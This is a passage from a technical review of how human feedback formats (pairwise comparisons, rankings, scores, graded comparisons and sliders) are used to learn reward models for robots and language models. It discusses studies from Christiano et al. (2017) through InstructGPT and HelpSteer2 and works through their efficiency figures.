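To test the method, Christiano and colleagues used tasks that already had a reward function and hid it from the learner. On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. They also replaced the human judges with a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, depending on the task. In the task with a four-legged robot, human answers worked better than the program's, apparently because people were instructed to favour clips in which the robot stood upright.

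With 1,400 of the program's answers, the robots did slightly better than with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model also assigned reward to behaviour that usually leads to reward, so the robots got useful guidance earlier.

The seven Atari games were harder. People gave 5,500 comparisons per game, and the results were mixed:

- In Beam Rider and Pong, 3,300 scripted answers came close to training on the real score.
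- In Breakout and Space Invaders, scripted answers never matched the real score, though the program still improved a great deal.
- In Q\*bert, the program trained on human answers failed to finish the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.
- In the racing game Enduro, human answers beat training on the real score. The score rises only when the player passes a car, which random driving rarely achieves, but the contractors also favoured clips that showed progress towards passing one.

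Each human result comes from a single run, so small differences between games mean little. The labour was cheap. About 5,000 answers cost around $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

### Why comparisons instead of scores

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because people gave them more consistently than scores, especially for the robots. That agrees with the Mechanical Turk experiments on distances and areas. Comparisons also had an advantage that didn't depend on people. When the researchers had a program supply each clip's exact total reward and trained the network to predict it, the results on the robot tasks were much worse than with comparisons, even though exact totals carry more information. The totals probably varied too much in size for the network to fit them well. On Atari, where the researchers had reduced each reward to little more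 than its sign, neither kind of answer was consistently better. So part of the advantage of comparisons may be that they are easier for the network to fit, and a better way of handling scores could remove that part.

Clip length also mattered. The robot tasks would have needed many more comparisons if annotators had compared single frames. Longer clips were more useful per answer but less useful per frame. Annotators needed some time to understand any scene, however short, and beyond a certain length their answering time grew roughly in proportion to the length of the clip. The researchers used the shortest clips in that proportional range.

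### Getting more from each answer

Much of the later saving came from changing how the robot practises, rather than from a new format or better questions. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) have the robot explore before anyone answers a question, seeking out states unlike those it has already visited. The first clips then show distinct behaviours instead of random twitching, which gives people something to judge. Whenever the reward model changes, the system also recalculates the rewards for all the robot's stored experience, so the robot can keep learning from old practice. The algorithms used in 2017 learned only from fresh practice.

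With 1,400 scripted answers, PEBBLE matched training on the true reward in three simulated walking and running tasks. An updated version of the 2017 method did worse than its equivalent trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 answers. On the four-legged robot, relabelling improved the results by a wide margin, and exploring first improved them further. Lee and colleagues also answered questions themselves and taught a one-legged robot to backflip with 50 comparisons. The 2017 work used 900, though the simulated robot was not identical.

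Manipulation tasks still took thousands of answers, with 25,000 for opening a drawer. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, generally needed 20 times fewer than PEBBLE because their reward model had already learned from ten earlier tasks. Their method searches for initial weights from which the network can adapt to a new task in a few training steps. But learning the earlier tasks took 1.5 million scripted comparisons, 6,000 for each of 25 variations per task. A program could supply these because the reward functions were already known. The method saves answers for someone who already has such a set of tasks and wants to add another.

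In small tests with people, four users each gave 48 answers to train a simulated arm to reach a point, and all four got better results than with PEBBLE. Performance began to fall when fewer than about 75% of a user's answers agreed with the true reward.

### Choosing better questions

A learner can also need fewer answers if it chooses which pairs to show. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information an answer gives about the gap is proportional to $P(1-P)$. This is 0.25 for a tie, 0.20 for a gap of 1 and 0.05 for a gap of 3, so close pairs are the most informative.

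Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, compared ways of choosing pairs in a simulation with 100 items of hidden quality. Their best scheme borrows from Swiss chess tournaments, in which players meet opponents with similar results. After each round it picks the pairs with the highest estimated $P(1-P)$. It needed fewer than 2,500 pairs on average, while random selection needed more than 17,500 to do better. All the schemes used pairwise comparisons, so the saving came entirely from how the pairs were chosen.

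That simulation involved no people and used a fixed set of 100 items. In robot training, the clips change as the policy improves, and the gains from choosing which pairs to show have been much less reliable. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models and showed people the pairs on which the models disagreed most, but on some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. In PEBBLE, choosing uncertain pairs helped on the four-legged robot and made no difference on two easier tasks. Hejna and Sadigh saw a clear benefit for opening a drawer and none for several other tasks.

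Hejna and Sadigh also noticed that the pairs with the most disagreement often looked identical to people. Two clips may differ only slightly in the angle of a joint. A program with access to the true reward can still rank them, but a person can only guess. They therefore let users skip such pairs and mixed in more random ones. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people will be inconsistent on close pairs, but it assumes that they can perceive a small difference in reward.

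### Comparing whole groups at once

Zhang, Carroll and colleagues (2022) changed the format in *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking*. Their system draws a map that places similar states close together. The annotator circles groups of states and ranks them, and the system converts the ranking into comparisons between individual states. Five groups of 20 states form ten pairs of groups with 400 state pairs each, so one short ranking produces 4,000 comparisons. Many of these are nearly redundant, so the method saves much less time than the count suggests.

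For a simulated arm, the time needed to match the best result from single comparisons fell from 3,345 seconds to 1,330, a speedup of about 2.5 times. For a simulated cheetah learning to stand on its head, it fell from 12,489 seconds to 1,800, a speedup of about 7 times. Most of the annotators were programs, with timings taken from short sessions with real people. The baseline had error-free answers, which favoured it, but it compared single states at an assumed three seconds each. Christiano and colleagues had already found single frames much less useful than clips, so the gain over ordinary clip comparisons is probably smaller.

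### Summed reward or regret

The formula assumes that people judge a clip by adding up the reward within it. Knox and colleagues dispute this with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading straight for the wall but hasn't hit it when the clip ends. In the other, the car avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher summed reward because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would surely prefer the second.

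Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret, which measures how far the decisions in a clip $\sigma$ fall short of the best possible ones:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

Here $V^*(s_t)$ is the total future reward from state $s_t$ if the robot always acts optimally. $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is the total if it first takes action $a_t$ and then acts optimally. Perfect decisions have zero regret. The Bradley–Terry formula stays the same, except that negative regret replaces summed reward.

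To test this, they taught people a delivery game with known payoffs and collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 of them. The average loss was 0.57 when the formula used regret and 0.62 when it used summed reward, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. These losses amount to giving the actual answer a typical probability of 57% with regret and 54% with summed reward. Regret describes people's answers better, but neither version predicts individual answers well. The regret version led to near-perfect driving more often when there were fewer than about 90 answers, and both versions always did with about 180 or more.

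The wrong interpretation of people's preferences can produce the wrong reward. Suppose that a robot in a corridor loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, but people prefer the first. The first has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 4, because each step away loses one point and undoing it loses another. A learner that assumes people compare summed rewards can explain the preference only by giving the two kinds of step different rewards. It learns 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away, plus any constant added to both, since the comparisons don't determine it.

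| Reward function | Step towards | Step away | One step back and forth | Best behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | −1 | −1 | −2 | Go to the goal |
| Learned, constant 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | Go to the goal |
| Learned, constant 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | +1 | Pace back and forth forever |

Both learned functions are wrong about the reward, but only the second makes the robot misbehave. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) found that using the learned function as a reward is often harmless. They ran 1,080 simulations comparing this approach with simply taking the highest-valued action in each state, a choice that doesn't change when a constant is added to every value. The two approaches performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, which approach did better depended, as they had predicted, on whether the robot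 could gain reward by going round in a loop.

Their analysis would also explain why training a robot on the 2017 reward model could work better than training it on the true reward. If the learned reward already reflects where each step leads, the robot doesn't have to learn the consequences itself.

The instructions given to annotators complicate the dispute. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge only what they saw. That is a request for summed reward, yet contractors judging Enduro still gave credit for progress towards passing a car. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) found that showing people each path's summed reward or regret, or teaching them to calculate it, moved their answers towards that measure. Rewording the question had a weaker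 and less reliable effect.

When people learned a measure in one game and then judged another, the training carried over for summed reward but not for regret, possibly because regret is tiring to work out. Closer agreement with the formula didn't always produce better reward functions. The answers of people trained to use summed reward produced comparatively poor ones. The meaning of a comparison therefore depends on the question and the training as well as on the two-button format.

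### The move to language models

Developers soon applied the same formula to text. Knox and colleagues (2023) trace its use from a 2019 system for summarising text to InstructGPT, ChatGPT, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. Two responses to the same prompt replace the two clips. The reward model gives each complete response one number, and the language model receives that number as its reward after the last word.

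Pairwise comparisons suited language models because people can recognise a good answer much more easily than they can define one. Nobody can write a reward function for a helpful explanation, and there is no final state to photograph as an example of the goal. A language model can also easily produce a second response to compare.

Some of the format's weaknesses also matter less for text. The reward model scores each response only once, so there is no constant added to the reward at each step that could make the system avoid finishing. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the difference between summed reward and regret largely disappears when training treats each response as a complete task.

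Researchers disagree about whether choosing pairs carefully saves much work. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) favours close pairs and reports more accurate reward models. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, favour pairs with a large predicted gap in quality, and report equal or better language models with as little as a sixth of the data. These results may be compatible, since close pairs help measure a reward precisely, while clear contrasts may give a language model better examples. But *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found that choosing pairs had little or no benefit over random selection when training language models directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It tested only one selection method, on models with at most 7 billion parameters.

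The meaning of a comparison is also ambiguous in conversations. A clarifying question provides nothing useful yet, but it may lead to a much better answer two turns later. Knox and colleagues point out that developers trained chat systems as if each turn were a complete task, without explaining why. If annotators consider where the conversation is heading, their choices already include the value of later turns, and the system can pick the highest-scoring response each time. If they judge only the current response, training will favour an immediate guess over a clarifying question.

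## Rankings and picks from a list: an experiment timed in seconds

An annotator who has read four responses can rank them all instead of judging them two at a time. A ranking carries more information than one comparison but takes longer to give, so counting answers alone makes long lists look better than they are. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues studied how quickly a system can learn which words people find positive or negative. They counted both answers and seconds, timing real people as they answered different kinds of question.

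### Three questions about words

The system starts with a word embedding, which represents each word by 300 numbers that reflect how people use it in text. It has to learn a weight for each number, plus an offset, and it classes a word as positive if the weighted sum is above zero. Nobody could state these 301 values, although anyone can say that "healthy" is positive and "scary" is negative. The annotator can answer in three formats:

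- **Label:** say whether one word is positive or negative.
- **Pick:** choose the most positive word in a list, or the most negative, and label that word.
- **Ranking:** put the whole list in order and mark where the positive words end, which labels all of them.

Rankings help the system find the boundary between positive and negative because people tend to give more extreme scores to words further from it. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues found that this relationship is roughly linear in several standard embeddings of words and images. If an annotator ranks "terrified" as more negative than "worried", the ranking provides evidence about the weights, even though both words have the same label.

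### Rankings as repeated picks

The general choice formula already covers a pick. For rankings, the researchers used the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of picks. The annotator picks the best item, sets it aside, picks the best of the rest, and continues until one item is left. If $r_1$ is the reward of the item in first place, $r_2$ the reward of the item in second place, and so on, the probability of the ranking is

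$$P(1 \succ 2 \succ \dots \succ K) = \prod_{j=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r_j}}{\sum_{k=j}^{K} e^{r_k}}$$

Suppose A, B and C have strengths $e^r$ of 4, 2 and 1. A comes first with probability 4/7, and B then beats C with probability 2/3, so the order A, B, C has probability 8/21, or 38%. The reverse order has probability 1/21, or 5%. The probabilities of the three orders that place A above B add up to 2/3, which is also the Bradley–Terry probability that A beats B. Rankings and comparisons can therefore train the same reward model.

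### Choosing the words

The system chooses each list to gain as much information as possible. It draws a sample of classifiers that fit the answers so far and looks for words on which they make confident but conflicting predictions. The expected gain is

$$H\Big[\tfrac{1}{N}\sum_n p_n(o)\Big] - \tfrac{1}{N}\sum_n H\big[p_n(o)\big]$$

where $p_n(o)$ is the probability that classifier $n$ assigns to the answer $o$, and $H$ is the uncertainty of a prediction in bits. If one classifier gives a word a 90% chance of a "positive" label and another gives it 10%, their average is 50%, which has an uncertainty of 1 bit. Each prediction alone has an uncertainty of 0.47 bits, so the expected gain is 0.53 bits. For a neutral word such as "table", both classifiers might predict 50%. The gain is then zero, because the only uncertainty comes from the annotators themselves.

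The 5,000 words in the experiment form about 26 trillion lists of four. The system avoids checking them all by building each list one word at a time, always adding the word that most raises the expected gain. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024) handles the same problem by searching random samples of the lists.

In every format, the system needed far fewer answers when the words were chosen well than when they were random. To reach 75% accuracy, it needed more than 2,000 labels of random words but only about 1,300 of chosen ones. For rankings of four words, the number fell from 315 to 196.

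### A sevenfold saving in answers

The researchers simulated the answers in these learning runs instead of collecting them from people. For each answer, they drew a score for every word from a distribution that matched the mean and spread of real people's scores. The simulated annotators disagreed about words as people do, but they never got tired or lost their place in a list.

The response times came from real people. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues recruited 101 participants through Prolific, an online service for finding study volunteers, and gave each of them 20 picks and 20 rankings on lists of two to eight words. After discarding participants who failed attention checks, they had data from 83 people for picks and 63 for rankings. For a list of $K$ words, the average times in seconds were close to

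$$t_{\text{pick}} = 4.01 + 0.63K, \qquad t_{\text{rank}} = -0.32 + 4.41K$$

Each extra word therefore added 0.6 seconds to a pick and 4.4 seconds to a ranking. Questions from late in a learning run took no longer than early ones with the same list length, so multiplying the number of answers by the average time gives a reasonable estimate of the total:

| Question | Answers to reach 75% accuracy | Seconds per answer | Total seconds |
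|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1,310 | 4.37 | about 5,700 |
| Pick from four and label | 468 | about 6.5 | about 3,060 |
| Rank four and mark the boundary | 191 | about 17.3 | about 3,310 |

Labels needed almost seven times as many answers as rankings but only 1.7 times as much time. Picks needed more than twice as many answers as rankings but took slightly less time.

The 8% gap between picks and rankings is too small to settle which is faster. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues give 191 rankings in one place and 196 in another, and round the number of picks to about 500 in their text, which would bring the two totals within 4% of each other. The timings also leave out participants who failed the checks, and more people failed on rankings, so a developer who had to pay for the discarded answers would have a stronger reason to prefer picks.

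The time for a label is even less certain, because the study timed only picks and rankings. The 4.37-second figure matches the average of the two fitted lines at a list length of one. Plain labels would be as fast as picks if an annotator could label a word in 2.3 seconds, which seems possible for someone who sees one familiar word and presses one of two keys.

The table in *Beyond Labels* lists a ranking of four words at about 4.3 bits, which doesn't match the paper's own formula. Four words have 24 possible orders and five possible places for the boundary, so there are $5! = 120$ possible answers and a maximum of $\log_2 120 \approx 6.9$ bits. A pick with a label has eight possible answers, or 3 bits. With the corrected figure, multiplying the number of answers used in the learning runs by the maximum bits per answer gives about 1,310 bits for labels, 1,400 for picks and 1,320 for rankings.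 The saving in answers was therefore close to what the number of possible answers would predict.

The researchers also simulated answers about the beauty of more than 20,000 landscape photographs. Rankings needed 84% fewer answers than labels to reach 63% accuracy. The researchers didn't time people on the photographs, so the saving in seconds is unknown.

### The best length for a list

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues then used the information rate to choose the format and the list length together. Based on the measured response times, the predicted rate for picks was highest with three words, while the rate for rankings kept rising up to ten words, the longest list they considered. Ranking ten words had the highest predicted rate overall.

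A simple calculation suggests why length helps rankings so much more. For a comparison, the information about the gap in reward is proportional to $P(1-P)$. Adding up this quantity over all the options gives 0.5 for a comparison between two equally good items. For a pick from $m$ equally good items, each with a probability of $1/m$, it gives

$$m \cdot \frac{1}{m}\Big(1-\frac{1}{m}\Big) = 1 - \frac{1}{m}$$

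This never exceeds 1, so a pick from even a very long list of similar items is worth less than two comparisons. A ranking is a series of picks, first from $K$ items, then from $K-1$, and so on down to two. Their values add up to 1.9 for four items and 7.1 for ten, and each extra item adds slightly more than the one before.

Saha and Gopalan (2018) prove in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* that, in the worst case, finding a nearly best item takes about as many picks from long lists as comparisons of two items, whereas ranked answers reduce the number. The words were an easier case because they all shared the same 301 unknowns, but after 1,000 picks the error was still only about 20% lower with lists of ten than with lists of two. Per second spent, picks from ten words reduced the error less than picks from three.

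The researchers report that asking the questions with the highest predicted rate cut learning time by more than 57% compared with well-chosen labels. With lists of four, picks cut it by 47% and rankings by 42%. But the longest list ranked in the timing study had eight words, so the prediction of 44 seconds for ten words relies on extending the fitted line. A curve based on the square of the list length fitted the data almost as well, and it predicts 52 seconds. The calculated rate is also higher for rankings than for picks at every length, even though picks saved more time with lists of four. Evidently, a bit of information about the weights doesn't improve accuracy by exactly the same amount in both formats.

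The result also depends heavily on the interface. When the researchers repeated the calculation with different response times but the same people and words, the best question changed from ranking ten words to picking from two, which is a pairwise comparison with a label added.

Response times measured with words may not hold for robot tasks. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) found that rankings of three options were as effective as picks from five for teaching a system, in a driving task and a lunar-landing task. At the speeds measured for words, the ranking would take 13 seconds and the pick 7. But if each option is a ten-second video, the annotator must watch 30 seconds of video to rank three and 50 to pick from five, so the ranking could easily be faster.

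### InstructGPT: one ranking, up to 36 pairs

OpenAI used rankings to train InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that follows instructions. To collect comparisons faster, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues asked about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The ranked data covered about 33,000 training prompts.

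The researchers split each ranking into every pair it implies and trained the reward model on the pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula. A list of $K$ responses yields

$$\binom{K}{2} = \frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

pairs, which is 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. At first they shuffled all the pairs into one large dataset, as if each were a separate judgment. The reward model then overfitted within a single pass through the data, which means that it learned peculiarities of the training examples that didn't carry over to new ones. Each response from a list of nine appears in eight pairs, so the model met the same text again and again.

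One mistake by an annotator can also affect several pairs. If an annotator misses a false statement in one of nine responses and ranks that response first, all eight pairs that contain it will favour it. A learner that treats the pairs as independent would count this one mistake as eight separate judgments. Even careful annotators often disagreed, and the training contractors agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons.

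Counting the pairs in a ranking overstates how much evidence it provides. Under the Plackett–Luce model, a ranking of four equally good items yields 6 pairs but carries as much information as 3.8 independent comparisons. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs but carries as much information as 12.3 comparisons, which is about a third as many but still a lot for one answer.

Ouyang and colleagues stopped the overfitting by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together in a single training example and averaging their losses. The reward model then scored each response only once, which took less computation, and learned from all its pairs in the same update. It also predicted new comparisons much better.

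### Learning from the whole list

A developer can avoid splitting rankings into pairs by fitting the Plackett–Luce formula to complete rankings. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares the two approaches mathematically. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and response, and that annotators rank exactly as the Plackett–Luce model predicts.

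Under these assumptions, both methods recover the true weights with enough data, as long as the lists cover the relevant differences between responses. This holds for splitting even though the pairs aren't independent. But with many rankings, fitting whole lists gives a smaller error. In simulations, this advantage was larger for lists of nine than for lists of four.

If the responses are equally good, the same model implies that splitting the lists takes about 6% more rankings to reach the same accuracy with four responses per list, and 14% more with nine. InstructGPT therefore probably lost little by splitting its lists, if its annotators behaved roughly as the model assumes.

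The proof is less useful for deciding how long a list should be. Zhu and colleagues' error bound for whole lists gets worse as the lists get longer, which they attribute to a loose analysis. They consider only short lists and cite advice to ask people about no more than seven options. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025) note in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* that earlier guarantees of this kind did not improve with longer lists, and they prove one that does, for a learner that chooses its questions as it goes.

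Accurate weights don't guarantee good behaviour either. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible actions in which a system that maximizes the fitted reward keeps performing badly on average, however many comparisons it has. The data contain too little information about one of the actions, so the system sometimes overestimates that action's reward by chance and chooses it. Penalizing rarely seen actions fixes the problem in their example, but asking for longer rankings of the familiar actions would not.

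Many later projects kept even less of each list than InstructGPT did. According to Tang and Feng's *Beyond Pairwise* (2025), academic researchers commonly score several responses with a reward model and keep only the best and the worst. Tang and Feng propose training language models directly on picks and partial rankings instead.

### What a ranking adds and what it leaves out

Besides reducing the number of answers needed, a ranking shows which preferences occur together in one person. Suppose half of the people prefer short answers to medium ones and medium ones to long ones, while the other half have the opposite order. Every pairwise comparison then splits 50–50, just as it would if nobody cared about length. Complete rankings reveal the two groups, because only two of the six possible orders appear. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) warns that splitting rankings into pairs discards their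 joint structure, which in this example is the evidence that the two groups exist.

When people are also inconsistent, separating the camps takes longer lists. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021) proves that rankings of $K$ items are almost always enough to distinguish $M$ groups, each of which follows its own Plackett–Luce model, if

$$M \le \left\lfloor \frac{K-2}{2} \right\rfloor!$$

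This guarantees two groups with lists of six, and six groups with lists of eight. Lists of four or five guarantee only one group, though they may sometimes be enough for more. *MoPLEx* (2026) applies such mixtures to language models and reports that they perform better than a single ranking model or mixtures fitted to pairs.

Like a comparison, a ranking doesn't show whether any item on the list is good. The boundary mark in the word experiment added that information, which is why its rankings could train a classifier so quickly. InstructGPT's contractors scored each response separately from 1 to 7, but the reward model's training formula used only the order of the responses.

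Forced rankings also hide ties. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged their contractors to mark responses of similar quality as tied, but they dropped the tied pairs from training, so the reward model never learned that those responses were about equally good. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) shows that when annotators must choose one of two options, researchers cannot tell from the answers alone whether people really disagreed or had no preference, even with more data or a better fitting method.

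A single ranking also doesn't show how much better one item is than another. If an annotator ranks three replies to a medical question, the first two might be excellent and the third dangerous, or all three might be safe and differ only in style. The gap between two replies' positions also depends on what else is on the list. Two replies of nearly equal quality can end up in first and fifth place if three others fall between them.

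As with comparisons, repeated rankings reveal how much better one reply is than another only where annotators rank them inconsistently. If everyone always puts the dangerous reply last, the rankings don't show whether its fault is serious or catastrophic. *ResponseRank* (2025) infers the size of these gaps by ranking the comparisons themselves from the strongest preference to the weakest, treating faster answers as a sign of stronger preferences.

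## Scores and prices: asking how much better

If an annotator always ranks a dangerous medical reply last, the rankings don't show how bad it is. To find out, we can ask the annotator to give each reply a number, grade the difference between two replies, or put a price on an improvement. These are all attempts to collect cardinal feedback, which measures how much better one option is than another on a scale where differences have meaning. Comparisons and rankings are ordinal feedback because they give only an order.

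The size of a difference matters most when a system has to take risks. *ResponseRank* describes a choice between a safe action with mediocre results and a risky one that usually goes well but is occasionally catastrophic. Suppose a good result has a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0, and the risky action fails one time in twenty. If failure has a reward of −5, the risky action is worth 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70 on average, and the system should take it. If failure has a reward of −100, the average is 0.95 − 5 = −4.05, and the system should take the safe action, even though the order of the three results is the same.

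### The case against scores

Many developers distrust scores because people use scales differently. One annotator might give a 3 to a reply that another would give a 4. The same annotator may grow stricter over an afternoon, and a decent reply looks better after five bad ones than after five good ones.

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested for the first of these problems using 150 Chinese paintings. Fifteen experts, five for each of three categories of painting, judged qualities such as brushwork and composition, both by scoring every painting from 1 to 5 and by comparing paintings in pairs.

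The experts agreed with each other more when they compared paintings than when they scored them. On a measure where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings, comparisons reached 0.795 and scores 0.697. Comparisons produced more agreement in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality, and the advantage tended to be larger for subjective qualities. Some of the gap would come from each expert giving 3,060 comparisons and only 250 scores, but Zhao and colleagues found that the advantage remained with equal numbers of judgments. Another likely reason is that a five-point scale forces many of the 50 paintings in a category to share a score.

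But the comparisons couldn't show how good any painting was. Although the scores were worse at ordering the paintings, they did provide this information. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the paintings whose scores the experts agreed on as fixed points to convert the comparisons into scores from 1 to 5. Two different conversion methods gave nearly the same results with these fixed points, differing by an average of 0.157 points. The average gap grew to 0.282 points without them.

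Scores also depend on whether annotators see another response at the same time. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators scored each response from 1 to 7, once by itself and once beside another response. The two sets of scores ranked the responses differently in 58% of 500 comparisons. Some of these differences may come from pairs that tied in one set but not in the other. The researchers suggest that people attend to different qualities when they see two responses together.

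A better interface might keep scores more consistent. In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained simulated robots on scores from 0 to 10. Their interface shows the annotator relevant attempts and their scores from earlier in the session, and lets the annotator correct old scores.

Liu and colleagues prefer scores because the learner can compare each new attempt with every earlier one, forming 79,800 pairs from 400 scores. As with rankings, these pairs are not independent evidence, and one careless score affects 399 of them. To limit the effect of such errors, the method treats a preference as more certain when the scores are further apart, assigning 94% certainty to a pair one point apart and 99.5% to a pair eight points apart. The method learned with less feedback than PEBBLE, which uses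 comparisons. In the main tests, though, a program generated the scores by converting the true reward to the 0–10 scale, so the results don't show whether a person's scores would stay consistent.

### Scores and graded comparisons of the same responses

For language models, scores did better than the arguments against them suggest. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both scores and comparisons for the same pairs of responses. Annotators first scored each response on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then picked the better response and rated it as slightly better, better or much better. They couldn't declare a tie, but they could reject both responses as invalid.

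Agreement on the graded comparisons was only moderate at first, at 0.489 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then kept the three most similar answers for each pair, and dropped pairs if those three still differed widely or if the average grade rounded to zero. Agreement rose to 0.878, compared with 0.791 for the helpfulness scores. Much of that rise is an automatic result of removing the disagreements.

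That left 7,118 pairs. The researchers used 6,766 of them to train reward models in several ways and kept the other 352 for validation. The test was RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model must pick the better of two responses:

| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness scores | 93.0 |
| Comparisons without grades | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, with the grade as a required gap | 91.5 |
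| Comparisons, with the grade as a weight | 92.7 |
| Scores first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

The two ways of using the grades change the Bradley–Terry loss differently. Let $d$ be the gap between the two predicted rewards, $P$ the predicted probability of the annotator's choice, and $m$ the grade, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". The weighted version multiplies the loss by the grade, and the other version subtracts the grade from the gap:

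$$-m \ln P(d) \qquad \text{and} \qquad -\ln P(d-m)$$

The weighted version counts a "much better" pair as three ordinary votes, while the required-gap version keeps training until the predicted rewards are well over three units apart. If the predicted rewards already differ by 4, a "much better" answer moves the model by 0.05 in the weighted version and 0.27 in the required-gap version, given a step size of 1. The weighted version probably did better because it uses the grade without fixing how many units of reward the grade stands for.

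Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as the training uses all the information the annotators gave. The 0.3-point difference between scores and weighted comparisons supports this. But the annotators compared the two responses just after scoring them, so the two formats may have agreed more than they would have with separate annotators.

The comparisons still captured preferences that the scores missed, since annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores. This would explain why comparisons computed from the scores trained reward models poorly in early experiments, and why using both formats worked best.

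A reward model trained on the scores mostly predicts numbers between 0 and 4, where 4 still means perfectly helpful, so a developer can discard every response below 3. The best model trained on comparisons gave rewards between −33.5 and 2.65 to the RewardBench responses. Those rewards are useful only for choosing among responses to the same prompt.

Annotators can use a scale inconsistently even when they are grading comparisons. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, by Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), more than 6,400 annotators graded over 40,000 pairs. Annotators from one company mostly rated one response "better" than the other, while another company's annotators often chose grades near the middle. The second group worked on multilingual conversations, which may have been easier, so the companies' habits may not fully explain the difference. Whatever the cause, weighting comparisons by their grades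 in training gives more influence to the company whose annotators grade more boldly.

In other projects, developers collect grades but don't use them. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an early system whose annotators marked their preferences on an eight-point scale. The developers reduced each rating to a plain choice before training the reward model.

Using the grades doesn't always help much. *ResponseRank* trained reward models on data in which annotators had marked each preference as slight or clear. Using these marks raised the score on a newer version of RewardBench by 0.6 points, which could be due to chance. Agreement between four annotators was a better sign of strength, adding 3.0 points, and training with it matched ordinary training while using about 30% fewer pairs. Response times worked poorly on this data, perhaps because the annotators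 also had extra questions to answer. Agreement is an imperfect substitute for strength, since four people can agree that a spelling correction is an improvement without caring much about it.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, replaced degrees with yes-or-no judgments on named qualities, such as whether code is readable. They used a language model to derive these judgments from written comments. They argue that people agree more easily on whether a response is concise than on whether it is concise or very concise. They dropped the 13.8% of judgments in which a response only partly met the standard, because "partly" could mean 10% or 90%. The resulting reward models beat Bradley–Terry models trained on similar data. But a yes-or-no judgment of accuracy doesn't show how serious an error is, so a wrong film date counts the same as a wrong drug dose.

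The grades in *HelpSteer2-Preference* have almost the same weakness. Annotators were instructed to choose "slightly better" only for minor differences, such as clarity and formatting, and "much better" whenever one answer was correct and the other wrong. "Much better" is the highest grade, 3, so a wrong date gets the same grade as a far more serious error.

### A slider between two robot paths

A slider allows finer distinctions than three grades. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, showed people two videos of a robot and asked them to move a slider towards the one they preferred. The further they moved it, the stronger the preference. The position $\psi$ runs from −1 to 1, and Wilde and colleagues assume that a perfectly consistent person would set it to

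$$\psi = \frac{r(P)-r(Q)}{\alpha\,\delta}$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are the two paths and $\delta$ is the largest gap in reward between any two available paths. The number $\alpha$ is the fraction of that gap at which the person moves the slider all the way. With $\delta = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.7$, a gap of 3.5 puts the slider halfway, and every gap from 7 upwards puts it at the end. The robot has to estimate $\alpha$ for each person, because people differ in how readily they use the ends of a scale.

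The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the robot's speed. From a plain choice, the robot learns only which of two sums is larger. A consistent slider position between the ends gives an equation instead of an inequality, which rules out many more combinations of weights.

In a simulated driving task with ten features, Wilde and colleagues compared the slider with a three-way choice of left, right or about equal. They measured how closely the learned weights matched the true ones in direction, with 1 as a perfect match. After 20 well-chosen questions, the slider reached 0.86 and the three-way choice 0.77. With random questions, the figures were 0.75 and 0.64, so the slider with random questions did almost as well as the three-way choice with well-chosen ones.

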